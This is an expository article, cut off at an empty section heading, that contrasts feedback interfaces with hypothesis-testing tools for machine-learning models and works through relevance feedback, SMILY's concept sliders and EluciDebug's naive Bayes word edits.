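# Interfaces for correcting what a machine-learning model shows, and tools for testing hypotheses about it

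## The two kinds of interface and where the contrast comes from

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers it learned from examples. Most people encounter one through an interface, such as a page of search results, a recommendation feed or a diagnosis on a clinic's screen. Many of these interfaces let people act on what they see. Some let them refine a search, correct a label or hide an unwanted item, while others let them change the model's input and check whether the output changes as expected.

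Suppose a mail program that sorts messages into folders has filed a message about a hockey league's trade deadline under a work project. One user drags the message to the sports folder so that the program will sort similar mail better. Another user suspects that the word "deadline" caused the mistake. She deletes the word from a copy of the message and runs the copy through the sorter to see which folder it goes to.

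The first user is working with a feedback interface, where a user's input changes, filters or corrects what a model shows. The second is using the program as a hypothesis-testing tool, an interface for predicting how a model will respond to a change, making the change and comparing the result with the prediction. ("Hypothesis" has its everyday sense here and doesn't imply a test of statistical significance.) The definitions depend on whether the user wants to improve the display or learn how the model behaves, so the same button can fall under either one.

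Dragging a message into a folder tells the program where the message belongs but not why. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's hockey messages in the sports folder. If she files one there by hand, she has to hope that the program learns from the topic and not the sender. If it learns from the sender, Bob's next message about their joint project may also go to sports. Alice has corrected one message without finding out what the program learned from the correction. By contrast, the user who deleted "deadline" has learned something about the sorter, but the original message is still in the wrong folder.

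### Three questions about any action

A little notation keeps the cases apart. Write x for the input, here the text of the message. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned, which retraining changes. Write s for the display settings, a broad category that takes in anything else the user can adjust: a filter, a sort order, the kind of similarity that a search should favour. The result r that appears on the screen depends on all three:

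r = R(x, θ, s)

where R stands for the whole path from input to screen. For any action a user takes, one can then ask what changes, what stays fixed, and what the user compares the result with.

| Action in the mail program | What changes | What stays fixed | What the user compares the result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag a message to another folder | θ, once the program retrains | x and s | The folder the user wanted |
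| Hide messages that the program is unsure about | s | x and θ | The list the user wanted |
| Delete a word from a copy and run it again | x | θ and s | The user's prediction, and the original result |

The column of fixed things matters because a usable test needs θ and s to stay the same while x changes to x′. If the mail program retrained itself every time somebody edited a message, the user would be comparing R(x, θ, s) with R(x′, θ′, s) after the deletion. If the message then moved to the sports folder, she could not tell whether the missing word or the new parameters had moved it. Feedback doesn't have this requirement, so someone who only wants a tidy sports folder can let the program change any number of parameters.

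The last column gives the user's purpose. A user giving feedback wants a particular result and judges the new screen by how close it comes, while a user testing a hypothesis predicts a result, which she may well not want. The prediction can also be modest, for instance that fixing a typing error should not change the folder. Confirming a prediction supports only a limited conclusion. If the copy without "deadline" goes to the sports folder, the word made a difference in this message, but deleting some other word might have done the same, and the result may differ for the next message.

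### The passage from 2022

The contrast comes from *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022). They built an interface for physicians who have to judge when to trust a model that classifies single beats from an electrocardiogram. In their survey of related research, they write that earlier work on interactivity mostly studied "using human feedback to modify or filter the information that is shown", while their own goal is to let users "probe the model and test hypotheses about its behavior". The 2021 preprint of the same title has the contrast in nearly the same words.

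They cite four works for the earlier approach. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY, an image search tool for pathologists with controls for indicating which kind of similarity matters in the case at hand. *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, Kim's 2015 doctoral thesis, is about models that explain groups of items through typical examples. In a talk on the same work, Kim described teachers clustering programming assignments to grade them faster. Kulesza and colleagues present EluciDebug, a prototype mail sorter that shows the words behind each prediction and lets the user reweight them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes Glass-Box, a system that explains credit decisions in conversation and lets the user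 say which facts an explanation should or should not rely on.

Suresh and colleagues name the What-If Tool as the existing tool most similar to their own editor. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues built it at Google and describe it in *The What-If Tool* (2019). It lets users edit a data point and run the model on it again. Suresh and colleagues say it differs from their editor in its audience, which is mainly people who already know machine learning. Wexler and colleagues give much the same account. They had hoped to serve journalists and activists too, but users need a trained model and a dataset to begin with, which narrowed the audience.

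The contrast fits the works behind it only loosely. "Modify or filter the information that is shown" describes SMILY, whose controls affect the search without changing the neural network. But it understates what users can do in EluciDebug, where their changes go into the classifier itself and so alter θ. Sokol and Flach had already divided the field differently, into systems where the user interacts with the model and systems where the user interacts with the explanation. They put the work of Kulesza and of Kim in the first group and their own in the second.

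Three of the four supposedly feedback-only works also involve testing. Cai and colleagues observed pathologists using the search controls for a new purpose, to check how the algorithm behaved. EluciDebug has a panel that shows how many messages contain a word as the user types it, which its designers count as a "what if" display. Glass-Box directly answers "What if?" questions. Tools for testing also existed before 2022. Wexler and colleagues list several older ones, including Prospector, in which a user changes a data point's feature values to see how they affect the prediction.

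So the passage, which includes the word "primarily", is best taken as a claim about emphasis. Suresh and colleagues add the combination of deliberate testing as the purpose and end users as the audience. End users are people who use a model's output for some task and need not know any machine learning.

### Where the feedback tradition began

Most of the feedback work descends from a line of research called interactive machine learning. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Power to the People* (2014), credit Fails and Olsen with bringing the term into the study of human-computer interaction in 2003. Fails and Olsen's system, Crayons, let people with no knowledge of machine learning train a program to separate an object in a picture from its background. The user brushed over some pixels to mark them as foreground or background, the system classified the whole image, and the user brushed again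 where it had gone wrong. Most users said they were looking for the parts that the system had misclassified, which in the terms above means they were comparing r with the result they wanted.

The older way of working shows why this was attractive. Amershi and colleagues recount a project in which specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small. The specialists would then adjust the settings and bring new groups to the next meeting. Frustrated with this process, the specialists wrote algorithms that let people inspect many alternative groupings in one sitting.

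Amershi and colleagues define interactive machine learning as having model updates that are rapid (the model changes as soon as the user acts), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (the change is small). These properties make it easy to try a correction and see its effect, which also allows a kind of testing. Amershi and colleagues write of users steering a model through "focused experimentation with inputs and outputs". They also report a study by Kaochar and colleagues (2011) in which people taught missions to a simulated drone and could, at any point, test it to see what it had learned. Here, though, the testing served correction, because people tested the drone to decide what to teach it next.

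The looser phrase "human in the loop" doesn't help much to separate the two purposes, because it covers any arrangement in which a person's input affects what the system does next. Both of the mail program's users fit that description.

### Mental models and the two gulfs

Whether people correct a model or test it, they act on an idea of how it works. Kulesza and colleagues define mental models as internal representations that allow people to predict how a system will behave. People form them whether or not the system explains itself, and Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier research in which flawed mental models led users to behave in misinformed ways. Sokol and Flach distinguish a structural mental model, which is a detailed understanding of how the system operates, from a functional one, which is shallow but often enough. For the mail program, "messages with 'deadline' in them go to the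 project folder" is a functional model, while a structural model would include how the program weighs that word against all the others.

The two kinds of interface use mental models differently. Kulesza and colleagues wanted users to have a better mental model of the classifier because they expected this to help them correct it faster. Sokol and Flach make a similar point about film recommendations, where users ought to know whether a rating takes effect at once or after a delay, and how "liking" a film affects later suggestions. In a hypothesis-testing tool, the user's goal is the mental model itself, and they use each prediction to check it.

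Suresh and colleagues describe the obstacles users face with two further terms, taken from Hutchins, Hollan and Norman's 1985 work on direct manipulation interfaces. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a user wants to do and what the interface lets them do. Alice faces it when she wants to express "sports, if it mentions hockey" but can only drag a message. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the interface displays and how the user thinks about the subject. Alice faces it when all she can see is a folder name.

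The heartbeat interface illustrates how each gulf can be narrowed. Physicians think of a beat as broad or narrow, so Suresh and colleagues worked with a cardiologist to design an editor that can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the signal. A physician who believes that a beat's narrowness affected the prediction can stretch the beat and see whether the prediction moves towards "normal". Hardly anyone could have tested that hypothesis if the editor had offered only the individual measurements along the curve. To narrow the gulf of evaluation, the interface displays real heartbeats that the model treats as similar, on the reasoning that people find a probability hard to interpret on its own.

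Kulesza and colleagues use "gulf of evaluation" slightly differently, to mean the gap between a user's mental model and the system's actual state. This definition suits feedback better because the system's state keeps changing during feedback. To address this gap, they mark every small shift in the classifier's predictions after each correction.

### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

Displaying "similar" heartbeats requires some measure of similarity, and both SMILY and the heartbeat interface get theirs from embeddings. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An embedding is such a list, treated as the coordinates of a point in a space where items that the model treats as similar lie close together. In the heartbeat model the list comes from the last hidden layer and has 32 numbers. Write e(x) for the embedding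 of a beat x. The distance between that beat and a stored beat z is then the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to 32 dimensions:

d(x, z) = √[ (e₁(x) − e₁(z))² + … + (e₃₂(x) − e₃₂(z))² ]

The interface computes this distance for each of the 81,123 beats in the training set and keeps the 50 closest, which are the nearest neighbours of x. Annotators have labelled each one, and the most common label among the 50 is the prediction. The physician has more reason to trust the prediction if 45 of the neighbours are normal beats than if 25 are normal and the rest belong to several kinds of arrhythmia.

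Closeness here is relative to the model. The embedding depends on θ, so retraining the network can change a beat's neighbours, and two beats that a cardiologist would never confuse can lie side by side. Cai and colleagues had the same problem with tissue images, where an image the algorithm rates as similar may be irrelevant to the diagnosis in question. They also note that directions in an embedding space can be meaningful. In some word embeddings, for example, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". SMILY's concept sliders depend on this property.

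A list of neighbours can serve either purpose. For a pathologist using SMILY, the neighbours are search results, and if they are poor, she adjusts the search until better ones appear. A physician testing the heartbeat model uses the neighbours as evidence. She stretches the beat, which gives a new input x′ with a new embedding e(x′). The 50 neighbours of that point replace the old ones, and she checks whether the mix of labels has shifted in the direction she predicted.

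## Refining a search without changing the model

Some feedback interfaces change only the query, without retraining the model. If the results are poor, the system can adjust the list of numbers that represents the query and look up its nearest neighbours again.

### Rocchio's formula

Relevance feedback is a long-established way to decide where to shift the query. The user marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the system uses those marks to revise the query. Salton and Buckley, in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, start from the observation that most users find it unclear how to formulate a query.

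The classic formula is Rocchio's, which Salton's SMART system popularised around 1970. Write q for the old query, P for the results the user marked as relevant and N for those marked irrelevant. The new query is

q′ = α q + β · mean(P) − γ · mean(N)

The query moves towards the average of the items the user marked relevant and away from the average of those marked irrelevant. The three weights set how much the old query and each group of marked items affect the new one.

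In text search of that period, each number in the list stood for a word. Suppose someone wants documents about the bird and types "crane". If the search tracks only three words (crane, wetland, hoist), her query is (1, 0, 0). The documents she marks as relevant average (0.5, 0.8, 0), and the building-site documents she rejects average (0.5, 0, 0.9). With typical weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the new query is (1.35, 0.64, −0.09). Rocchio's method sets negative word weights to zero, which leaves (1.35, 0.64, 0). Documents about wetlands now rank higher, although she never typed "wetland".

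The third weight is deliberately small. According to a textbook from Cambridge University Press (2008), positive feedback is much more valuable than negative, and many systems set γ to zero and accept only positive marks. This is probably because relevant documents resemble one another, while documents can be irrelevant in many different ways, so the average of the rejected ones has no clear direction. The same difficulty arose with SMILY's sliders.

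### CueFlik, which did learn something

In image search the user's wishes are often visual and hard to type. Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008), in *CueFlik*, built a web image search in which people taught the system concepts such as "product photo" or "scenic" by dragging in images that fitted and images that did not. CueFlik scored every other image by its distance to the nearest positive example, d₊, and to the nearest negative one, d₋:

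score = 1 − d₊ / (d₊ + d₋)

In CueFlik, an image at distance 1 from a positive example and 3 from a negative one scored 0.75. The distance was a weighted sum of distances for hue, brightness, edges, overall shape, texture and other features, and CueFlik learned the weights from the examples. If the positive images had nothing in common except being mostly yellow, and the negative ones were not yellow, hue received nearly all the weight.

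Unlike Rocchio, CueFlik changed what counted as similar and saved the result as a rule that the user could apply to later searches. People gave an average of 17.4 examples when they carried a rule over to new searches, compared with 24.2 when they started afresh each time. Fogarty and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the rules.

Their experiment, with twelve participants, also suggested that asking for too much feedback can lead to worse rules. Some versions of the interface showed the whole ranking while the user edited a rule, and others showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. People using the shorter view made better rules in less time and with fewer examples. Fogarty and colleagues suspect that the full ranking led people to keep adding hard-to-classify examples from the middle of the ranking, which made the rule worse.

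### SMILY's starting point

SMILY, the pathology image search introduced earlier, uses embeddings from a neural network, whereas CueFlik used hand-designed measures of colour and shape. Hegde, Hipp and colleagues (2019) describe SMILY's search engine in *Similar image search for histopathology*. The network turns a 300-by-300-pixel patch of tissue into an embedding of 128 numbers. During training, it received images in threes, two from one class and one from another, and learned to place the matching pair closer together. The training set held about 500 million images of things such as dogs, cats, trees and manufactured objects, but no pathology images.

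In Hegde and colleagues' test on prostate tissue, at least one of the search's top five results had the same tissue feature as the query 62.0% of the time, against 44.2% for an older image-matching technique and 28.3% for random selection. Some results counted as misses were probably correct, since the annotators had not labelled every feature in every patch. A pathologist may want images with the same stain, the same type of gland or the same grade of cancer, and the query image does not indicate which. Hegde and colleagues conclude that a search engine with no information about the user's intent should return a broad mix of results.

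Cai and colleagues designed three tools to supply that information after working with three pathologists for several months. The pathologists wanted, for example, to focus the search on one gland, or to ignore inflammation until later.

**Refine-by-region** lets the pathologist crop the part of the image that matters. The crop becomes the new query, and SMILY compares it only with stored patches of a similar size. The network accepts only certain proportions, so if the pathologist draws a long thin box, SMILY draws a red outline around the area it will actually use.

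**Refine-by-example** lets users pick out good results and ask for more like them. SMILY averages the embeddings of the chosen images and searches from that point. It drops the original query, so the method is equivalent to Rocchio's formula with α and γ set to zero and β set to one. Cai and colleagues chose this design after users in early trials found results easier to interpret when they stayed close to the chosen examples.

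**Refine-by-concept** offers sliders with names such as "fused glands". Unlike the other two tools, it lets the user ask for something that appears neither in the query image nor in any result on the screen.

In the notation R(x, θ, s), the crop changes the input x, while the examples and sliders change the settings s. All three leave θ fixed, which is part of why pathologists could use them to test the algorithm.

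### How a slider gets its direction

Each slider depends on a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in embedding space along which a named concept becomes more present. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) as a way to ask about a model's decisions in terms people use. Someone can choose a concept after training and define it with a set of examples, even if the network did not learn it by name.

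For SMILY, two pathologists went through 100 images and recorded which concepts each one contained. For a given concept, a simple linear classifier then looked for a boundary in the 128-dimensional space, with the images that contain the concept on one side and a random selection of images without it on the other. Such a boundary is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a straight line that divides a sheet of paper. The CAV, V, is the direction at right angles to it, pointing to the side with the concept. Setting the slider to t moves the query to

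q′ = q + t V

and SMILY fetches the nearest neighbours of the new point.

Expert labels are expensive, so Cai and colleagues checked how many each slider needed. They compared CAVs learned from a few labels with CAVs learned from all of them, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. With 20 labels the similarity was about 0.9, an angle of roughly 26 degrees. This is strong agreement, because two directions picked at random in 128 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.

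Twenty labels can be enough because the network has already arranged the images, and the classifier only has to find the direction that corresponds to fused glands. The check shows that 20 labels and the full set lead to nearly the same direction, but both could still capture something other than fused glands. The classifier's success in separating its examples also doesn't show that the direction is right, because with 128 coordinates a hyperplane can separate almost any 20 images, however they are labeled. Pathologists had to judge whether the sliders did what their names described.

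### When a slider moves and nothing happens

To see how these sliders behave, suppose the query is (1, 0) and the concept direction is (0, 1) in a two-dimensional space. The database holds two images, A at (0.9, 0.1) and B at (0.6, 0.7). B contains much more of the concept, while A looks much more like the query.

| Slider | Query moves to | Distance to A | Distance to B | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
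| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.81 | A |
| +0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.45 | A |
| +0.8 | (1, 0.8) | 0.71 | 0.41 | B |

At +0.5 the query has moved a long way, but the top result doesn't change until +0.525. A user who stopped at +0.5 might wrongly conclude that the slider was broken or that the concept made no difference. SMILY displays about 15 results at a time, so a small movement is more likely to change something on the page, but the query can still move without any visible effect.

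Expanding the squared distance from the shifted query to a stored image z explains the switch:

‖q + tV − z‖² = ‖q − z‖² − 2t V·(z − q) + t²‖V‖²

The last term is the same for every image, so it cannot affect the order. The first measures how much an image differs from the original query, and the second measures how much further it lies along the concept direction. The slider sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Low settings rank images by their resemblance to the query, but at high settings the concept outweighs resemblance, and the results may have little else in common with the patient's tissue.

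One pathologist noticed this effect when SMILY, with the fused-glands slider at its maximum, returned glands more fused than any in his case. He asked for a way to keep the cancer pattern he had been looking at, and worried that he was reading his own interpretation into the results.

### Blind ratings of the three tools

Before testing SMILY on a diagnostic task, Cai and colleagues checked whether each tool changed the results in the intended way. Pathologists compared pairs of result sets from before and after refinement, without knowing which was which, and rated on a seven-point scale how much of the desired feature each set contained.

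| Tool | Query images | Mean rating without refinement | Mean rating with refinement | Share of cases with more of the feature after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

The rows for examples and concepts are directly comparable because both tools worked on the same images and the same four concepts (the proportion of connective tissue, or stroma; an overstained slide; fused glands; tubular glands). The region tool's test favoured it, because the important structure in the images was small and cropping was the obvious remedy.

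The concept tool did best and rarely failed. But the raters judged only whether the results showed more of the feature, so a search that ignored similarity to the query and returned only fused glands would have scored very well.

In a further check, a pathologist looked at the images for each concept without seeing its name and said what they had in common. For most concepts, the pathologist named the correct one and nothing else. For fused glands, the pathologist also named three other features, two of which tend to accompany fused glands biologically.

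### Twelve pathologists

The main study compared SMILY with a conventional interface that listed the most similar images in order. Twelve pathologists, with ten years of experience on average, each assessed six images of prostate tissue, three with each interface. Cai and colleagues chose images that earlier pathologists had disagreed on, so that the task would not be trivial.

The pathologists rated the examples they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis, 4.7 against 3.7 out of seven. They reported slightly less effort (2.8 against 3.3) and no difference in frustration. Their trust in the system increased more, with capability rated 6 against 4.7 and benevolence, a standard component of trust in research on organisations, rated 5.8 against 2.6. All twelve preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally".

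According to the activity logs, people using the conventional interface paged through the results, moving on 2.6 pages on average. With SMILY, they mostly stayed on the first page (moving on 0.4 pages on average) and adjusted the query.

Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the interfaces (p = 0.55), and neither did the pathologists' confidence. This is only weak evidence that SMILY does no harm, and it doesn't show that SMILY helps. Twelve pathologists each diagnosed three images per interface, 36 in total, so a difference of ten percentage points would be three or four cases. Cai and colleagues say that only a full clinical trial could detect subtle differences. The participants could also see which version had the extra tools, which may have influenced their ratings. The study does establish that experts liked having control and trusted the system more for it, but it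 would take evidence about accuracy to show whether the extra trust was deserved.

### Where refinement went wrong

The example tool worked less well when the examples were impure, because an average keeps whatever the chosen images share, including features the user never meant to select. One pathologist kept choosing images with a lot of stroma because his results contained little else, and each round gave him more of it. He broke this cycle by switching to a concept slider, which could move the query to a part of the space that none of his examples came from. Cai and colleagues found that refinement reduced the desired feature in 7% of blind ratings, either because the examples were impure or because the results contained no good example to choose.

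The example tool was also slower, with a median of 86 seconds per round compared with 15 for the sliders. People needed time to choose their images and, when the change was subtle, to decide whether the results had improved.

CueFlik's users had run into a similar problem. Some built a good visual rule and then tried to narrow it by meaning, adding images that were related in subject but looked different. They expected the visual part of the rule to stay the same. CueFlik could not distinguish images added for their appearance from images added for their subject, and the new rankings seemed unpredictable.

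The sliders had trouble with confounded concepts. At its maximum setting, the fused-glands slider sometimes returned harmless stroma, which contains small dots that look like extremely fused glands. This was jarring because the two have opposite medical meanings. Cai and colleagues suggest including such lookalikes among the negative examples when training a CAV, so that the boundary must separate the two.

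Confounding can also come from features that really do occur together. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties both appear mostly on men. CAVs trained in the ordinary way for these concepts point in similar directions. If their cosine similarity were 0.6, each step towards "beard" would also be six tenths of a step towards "necktie". The paper adjusts the directions after training, using a penalty that pushes them towards right angles while keeping each pointed at its own concept. Even with this adjustment, a search engine cannot retrieve an image with one feature and without the other if the hospital's archive contains none.

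The third failure was at the negative end of the slider. Users expected "less fused" to bring up separate glands, but it sometimes brought up tissue with no glands at all, because the negative training examples were a random selection of images without fused glands, which could include images with no glands. The slider therefore ran from "fused glands" to "anything else", much as Rocchio's irrelevant documents have nothing in common except being irrelevant. Cai and colleagues retrained the CAVs with examples of the opposing concept as the negatives, so that each end of the slider represented a specific concept.

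### What has changed since SMILY

The biggest change is that people can now describe what they want in words. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, places pictures and text in the same embedding space, so a typed phrase can be used to search for images. SMILY needed labelled examples for each slider, but a user of a system like this can type the concept, provided the model has learned what it looks like. Older forms of feedback are still used. In *Revisiting Relevance Feedback for CLIP-based Interactive Image Retrieval* (2024), the user marks each of the first results yes or no, and the system updates its retrieval method and searches again.

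*AiSearch* (Koksal, Leong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to large collections of images and video. Its thumbs-up button works rather like refine-by-example, except that it still uses the original query, which SMILY discarded at this point. AiSearch runs each approved image through the model again together with the user's original text, then averages the resulting embeddings.

The thumbs-down button removes the rejected image and anything almost identical to it (a cosine similarity above 0.95, by default), then fills the gaps with new results. It subtracts nothing from the query, which avoids the problem of what the opposite of an image would be. But because the query doesn't change, the system learns little from a rejection. AiSearch also lets users run one query through several of its 17 models and compare the results, which changes θ by switching models instead of retraining one.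 Koksal and colleagues measured how well the models detect unusual events in surveillance footage, but not whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons improve a search.

A sparse autoencoder can find concept directions that people name afterwards, whereas a CAV requires someone to choose the concept first. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at once. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies one to text search, on the expectation that individual entries will correspond to concepts a person can recognise.

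These entries can work as sliders. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) amplified chosen entries in the embedding of a query or document, converted the list back into an ordinary embedding and checked whether the search returned more texts of the intended category. The search for a suitable strength started from a tiny value and doubled it each time. A person using a slider also has to find a suitable strength, as the two-dimensional example showed. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses the method to study what happens inside a search model when extra words are added to a query, as "wetland" was added to "crane". Both papers study how search models work internally, and they leave open whether end users would understand the sliders.

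Other recent systems try to show users how the search engine has interpreted their queries. *GenIR* (2025) is designed for people looking for a picture they have in mind. After each round, an image generator draws the system's current interpretation of the query, and the user compares the drawing with the picture she has in mind and rewrites the query. This narrows the gulf of evaluation more directly than a page of near misses does, because the drawing can reveal a misunderstanding that no stored image shows. *DIR-TIR* (2025) combines such generated images with a dialogue that refines the description.

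The mismatch that Cai and colleagues met between a model's measure of similarity and the user's has, if anything, become harder to deal with. Ma and Ngo (2025), in *Robust Relevance Feedback for Interactive Known-Item Video Search*, point out that people could judge similarity fairly well when it was based on colour and texture, but have little sense of what makes two modern embeddings close. A user who picks the video that looks closer to her target may therefore push the target further down the list. Their system asks for a simpler judgement by showing two videos at a time and asking which is closer. It also keeps several embedding spaces and tries to predict, for each answer, which of them the user's judgement agrees with, so that it can ignore the rest.

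In their tests with simulated users, this brought the target to first place in more than 60% of searches where it had started between 10th and 50th, and in over 40% where it had started between 1,000th and 5,000th. Each simulated choice was a majority vote among the same embedding spaces the system used, so most of the spaces were bound to agree with the simulated user. A real person may judge by something that none of these spaces captures.

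## Correcting the model through its explanations and examples

SMILY's controls don't change the network's parameters θ, so a refinement helps with only one search. A lasting correction has to change θ. The usual way is to give the program more labelled examples, but a label doesn't show which part of the example mattered. Alice had this difficulty with the hockey messages. Other systems let the user correct something more specific, such as the weight of a word or the example that represents a group.

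### How EluciDebug scores a message

In Kulesza and colleagues' method, explanatory debugging, the user corrects a prediction by editing the reasons displayed for it. Their system, EluciDebug, uses a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from individual words. They chose this classifier because it can respond to an edit immediately and an interface can show its whole calculation with little simplification.

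The probability that message d belongs in folder c is

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) · Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the folder's share of all the training messages. Pr(d) is the same for every folder, so it has no effect on which one wins. The classifier works out the remaining term by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the message, counting a word twice if it appears twice:

Pr(d | c) = product of Pr(w | c) over all words w in d

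The method is "naive" because it treats words as if they occurred independently of one another. The probability of each word comes from

Pr(w | c) = (p(w, c) + F(w, c)) / (Σp + ΣF)

F(w, c) is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages, and the two sums run over all the words the classifier tracks. The term p(w, c), usually set to 1, stops a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the product to zero. EluciDebug lets the user set this term, and raising it has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to the folder.

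### One message before and after an edit

Suppose the sorter tracks ten words and has two folders, sports and project. Each folder has five training messages, in which the tracked words occur 30 times in all. Every p starts at 1, so the denominator is 10 + 30 = 40 for both folders. A new message reads "hockey trade deadline". Those three words occur 3, 3 and 1 times in the sports folder and 0, 3 and 11 times in the project folder.

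| Word | Project | Sports before the edit | Sports after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hockey | 1/40 = 0.025 | 4/40 = 0.10 | 14/50 = 0.28 |
| trade | 4/40 = 0.10 | 4/40 = 0.10 | 4/50 = 0.08 |
| deadline | 12/40 = 0.30 | 2/40 = 0.05 | 2/50 = 0.04 |
| Product | 0.00075 | 0.0005 | 0.000896 |

The folders are the same size, so only the products matter. Before the edit, the message has a 60% probability of belonging to the project folder and goes there. The user then raises p for "hockey" in the sports folder from 1 to 11. This increases the probability of the sports folder from 40% to 54%, so the message moves there.

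EluciDebug's display helps the user find an edit like this one. It shows the message's words as a cloud. Each word's colour indicates the folder where it is more probable, and its size depends on the ratio between its probabilities in the two folders. Here "deadline" would be the largest word, with a ratio of 6, in the project folder's colour. "Hockey" would be next, with a ratio of 4, in the sports folder's colour. A bar chart underneath compares the sizes of the folders. The user makes the edit in another panel, which lists every word the classifier uses. She can add or remove words there, or drag a word's bar up or down to change its importance for a folder.

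She could also have filed the message under sports by hand. That would have worked slightly better for this message, giving sports a probability of 60%, but it would also have made the classifier associate "deadline" with sports. The probability of sports for a message containing only "deadline" would have risen from 14% to 22%, whereas the edit to "hockey" lowers it to 12%.

Raising the probability of "hockey" also lowers those of "trade" and "deadline", because the word probabilities within a folder add up to one. If the league's next message reads only "trade deadline", its probability of being sports will be 10% instead of 14%.

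Kulesza and colleagues also had to stop later labels from outweighing the user's edits. As a folder fills up, F grows, and a fixed p would have less and less effect. EluciDebug therefore keeps the ratio of p to F constant. If "hockey" later goes from 3 occurrences to 6, its p rises from 11 to 22. Because an edit can make predictions worse, an unlimited undo button lets users reverse any change to the words.

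### The experiment with 77 people

Kulesza and colleagues compared EluciDebug with a version without explanations or word editing, in which people could only label messages. None of the 77 participants had programming experience beyond an introductory course. Forty used the full version and 37 the reduced one. They had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible at separating hockey messages from baseball messages. The program started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

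Afterwards, participants read twelve very short messages, predicted where a classifier would put each one and gave a reason. A grader who didn't know which version they had used scored the reasons. People who had used the full version scored 15.8 out of 24, against 10.4 for the others. The paper reports this as a 52% gain in understanding.

| What decided the prediction | Maximum score | Labels only | Full version |
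|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious word | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| A subtle word, not normally linked to the topic | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| The sizes of the folders | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Only the difference for subtle words was statistically significant. This part of the test also favoured the full version, because its users received a display of important words, similar to the one in EluciDebug, along with the questions. They could look up the subtle words, while the other group had to infer them from the training messages. The result shows that people could read the display and apply it to new messages, but it is weaker evidence of what they had learned and remembered. Most people in both groups failed every question about folder size, although the full version included a chart of it.

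Kulesza and colleagues measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and is usually right when it assigns a message to that topic. Each action raised F1 by an average of 0.34% in the full version and 0.16% in the reduced version, so corrections were about twice as efficient in the full version. The final scores were 0.85 for the full version and 0.77 for the reduced one.

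Some of this advantage may come from using more words. The reduced version always used the ten most informative words, while people with the full version added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, which left them with about 36. But in earlier tests, increasing the number of automatically chosen words from 10 to 50 had helped little, so the users' choice of words probably mattered more than the number.

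In a different analysis, Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, and the labels-only group did better, reaching 0.94 to the other group's 0.87. The labels-only group had labelled 182 messages on average, and the other group only 47. This shows that a user with plenty of messages and enough patience can do well without explanations. It doesn't show that word edits do harm, because the analysis left them out. The editing tools also seem to have discouraged labelling. Three people with these tools labelled nothing, while everyone in the labels-only group labelled at least 56 messages.

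### Groups, prototypes and important features

EluciDebug's users knew which folders they wanted, but someone with hundreds of unsorted items may first need the program to propose groups. Items can often be grouped in more than one reasonable way. For example, a shop could group its customers by what they buy or where they live.

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes each group of items by a prototype, which is a real item from the data, and a set of important features. In a collection of recipes, the model formed a group whose prototype was "Generic chili recipe" and whose important features were beer, chili powder and tomato. Other ingredients in the prototype, such as garlic and onion, did not define the group.

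The model assumes that members of a group tend to copy the prototype, but only in the important features. For each possible value v of a feature, it sets a weight:

g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature is important and v is the prototype's value

g(v) = λ otherwise

Suppose the items are either red or yellow, the prototype is red, and the settings are the typical λ = 1 and c = 50. If colour is important, the weights are 51 for red and 1 for yellow, so the expected share of red in the group before seeing any data is about 98%. If colour is unimportant, both weights are 1 and the expected share is 50%. An item can also take different features from different groups, as when a film fan shares one person's taste in horror and another's in action films.

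The model finds the groups with Gibbs sampling. It starts from a random arrangement and repeatedly redraws one part of it (a group assignment, a prototype or the status of a feature) given everything else, so that arrangements that fit the data become more likely.

To test whether prototypes help people understand groups, Kim, Rudin and Shah asked 24 people to assign recipes to groups, knowing only the ingredients. People were right 85.9% of the time when each group was represented by a prototype's ingredients, and 71.3% of the time when the groups came from a standard topic model and were represented by their most probable ingredients. The prototypes appeared without their important features marked, so the examples themselves must have made the difference. Participants took about the same time with both and reported no clear preference, which suggests they didn't notice how much better they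 did with prototypes.

### Editing the groups

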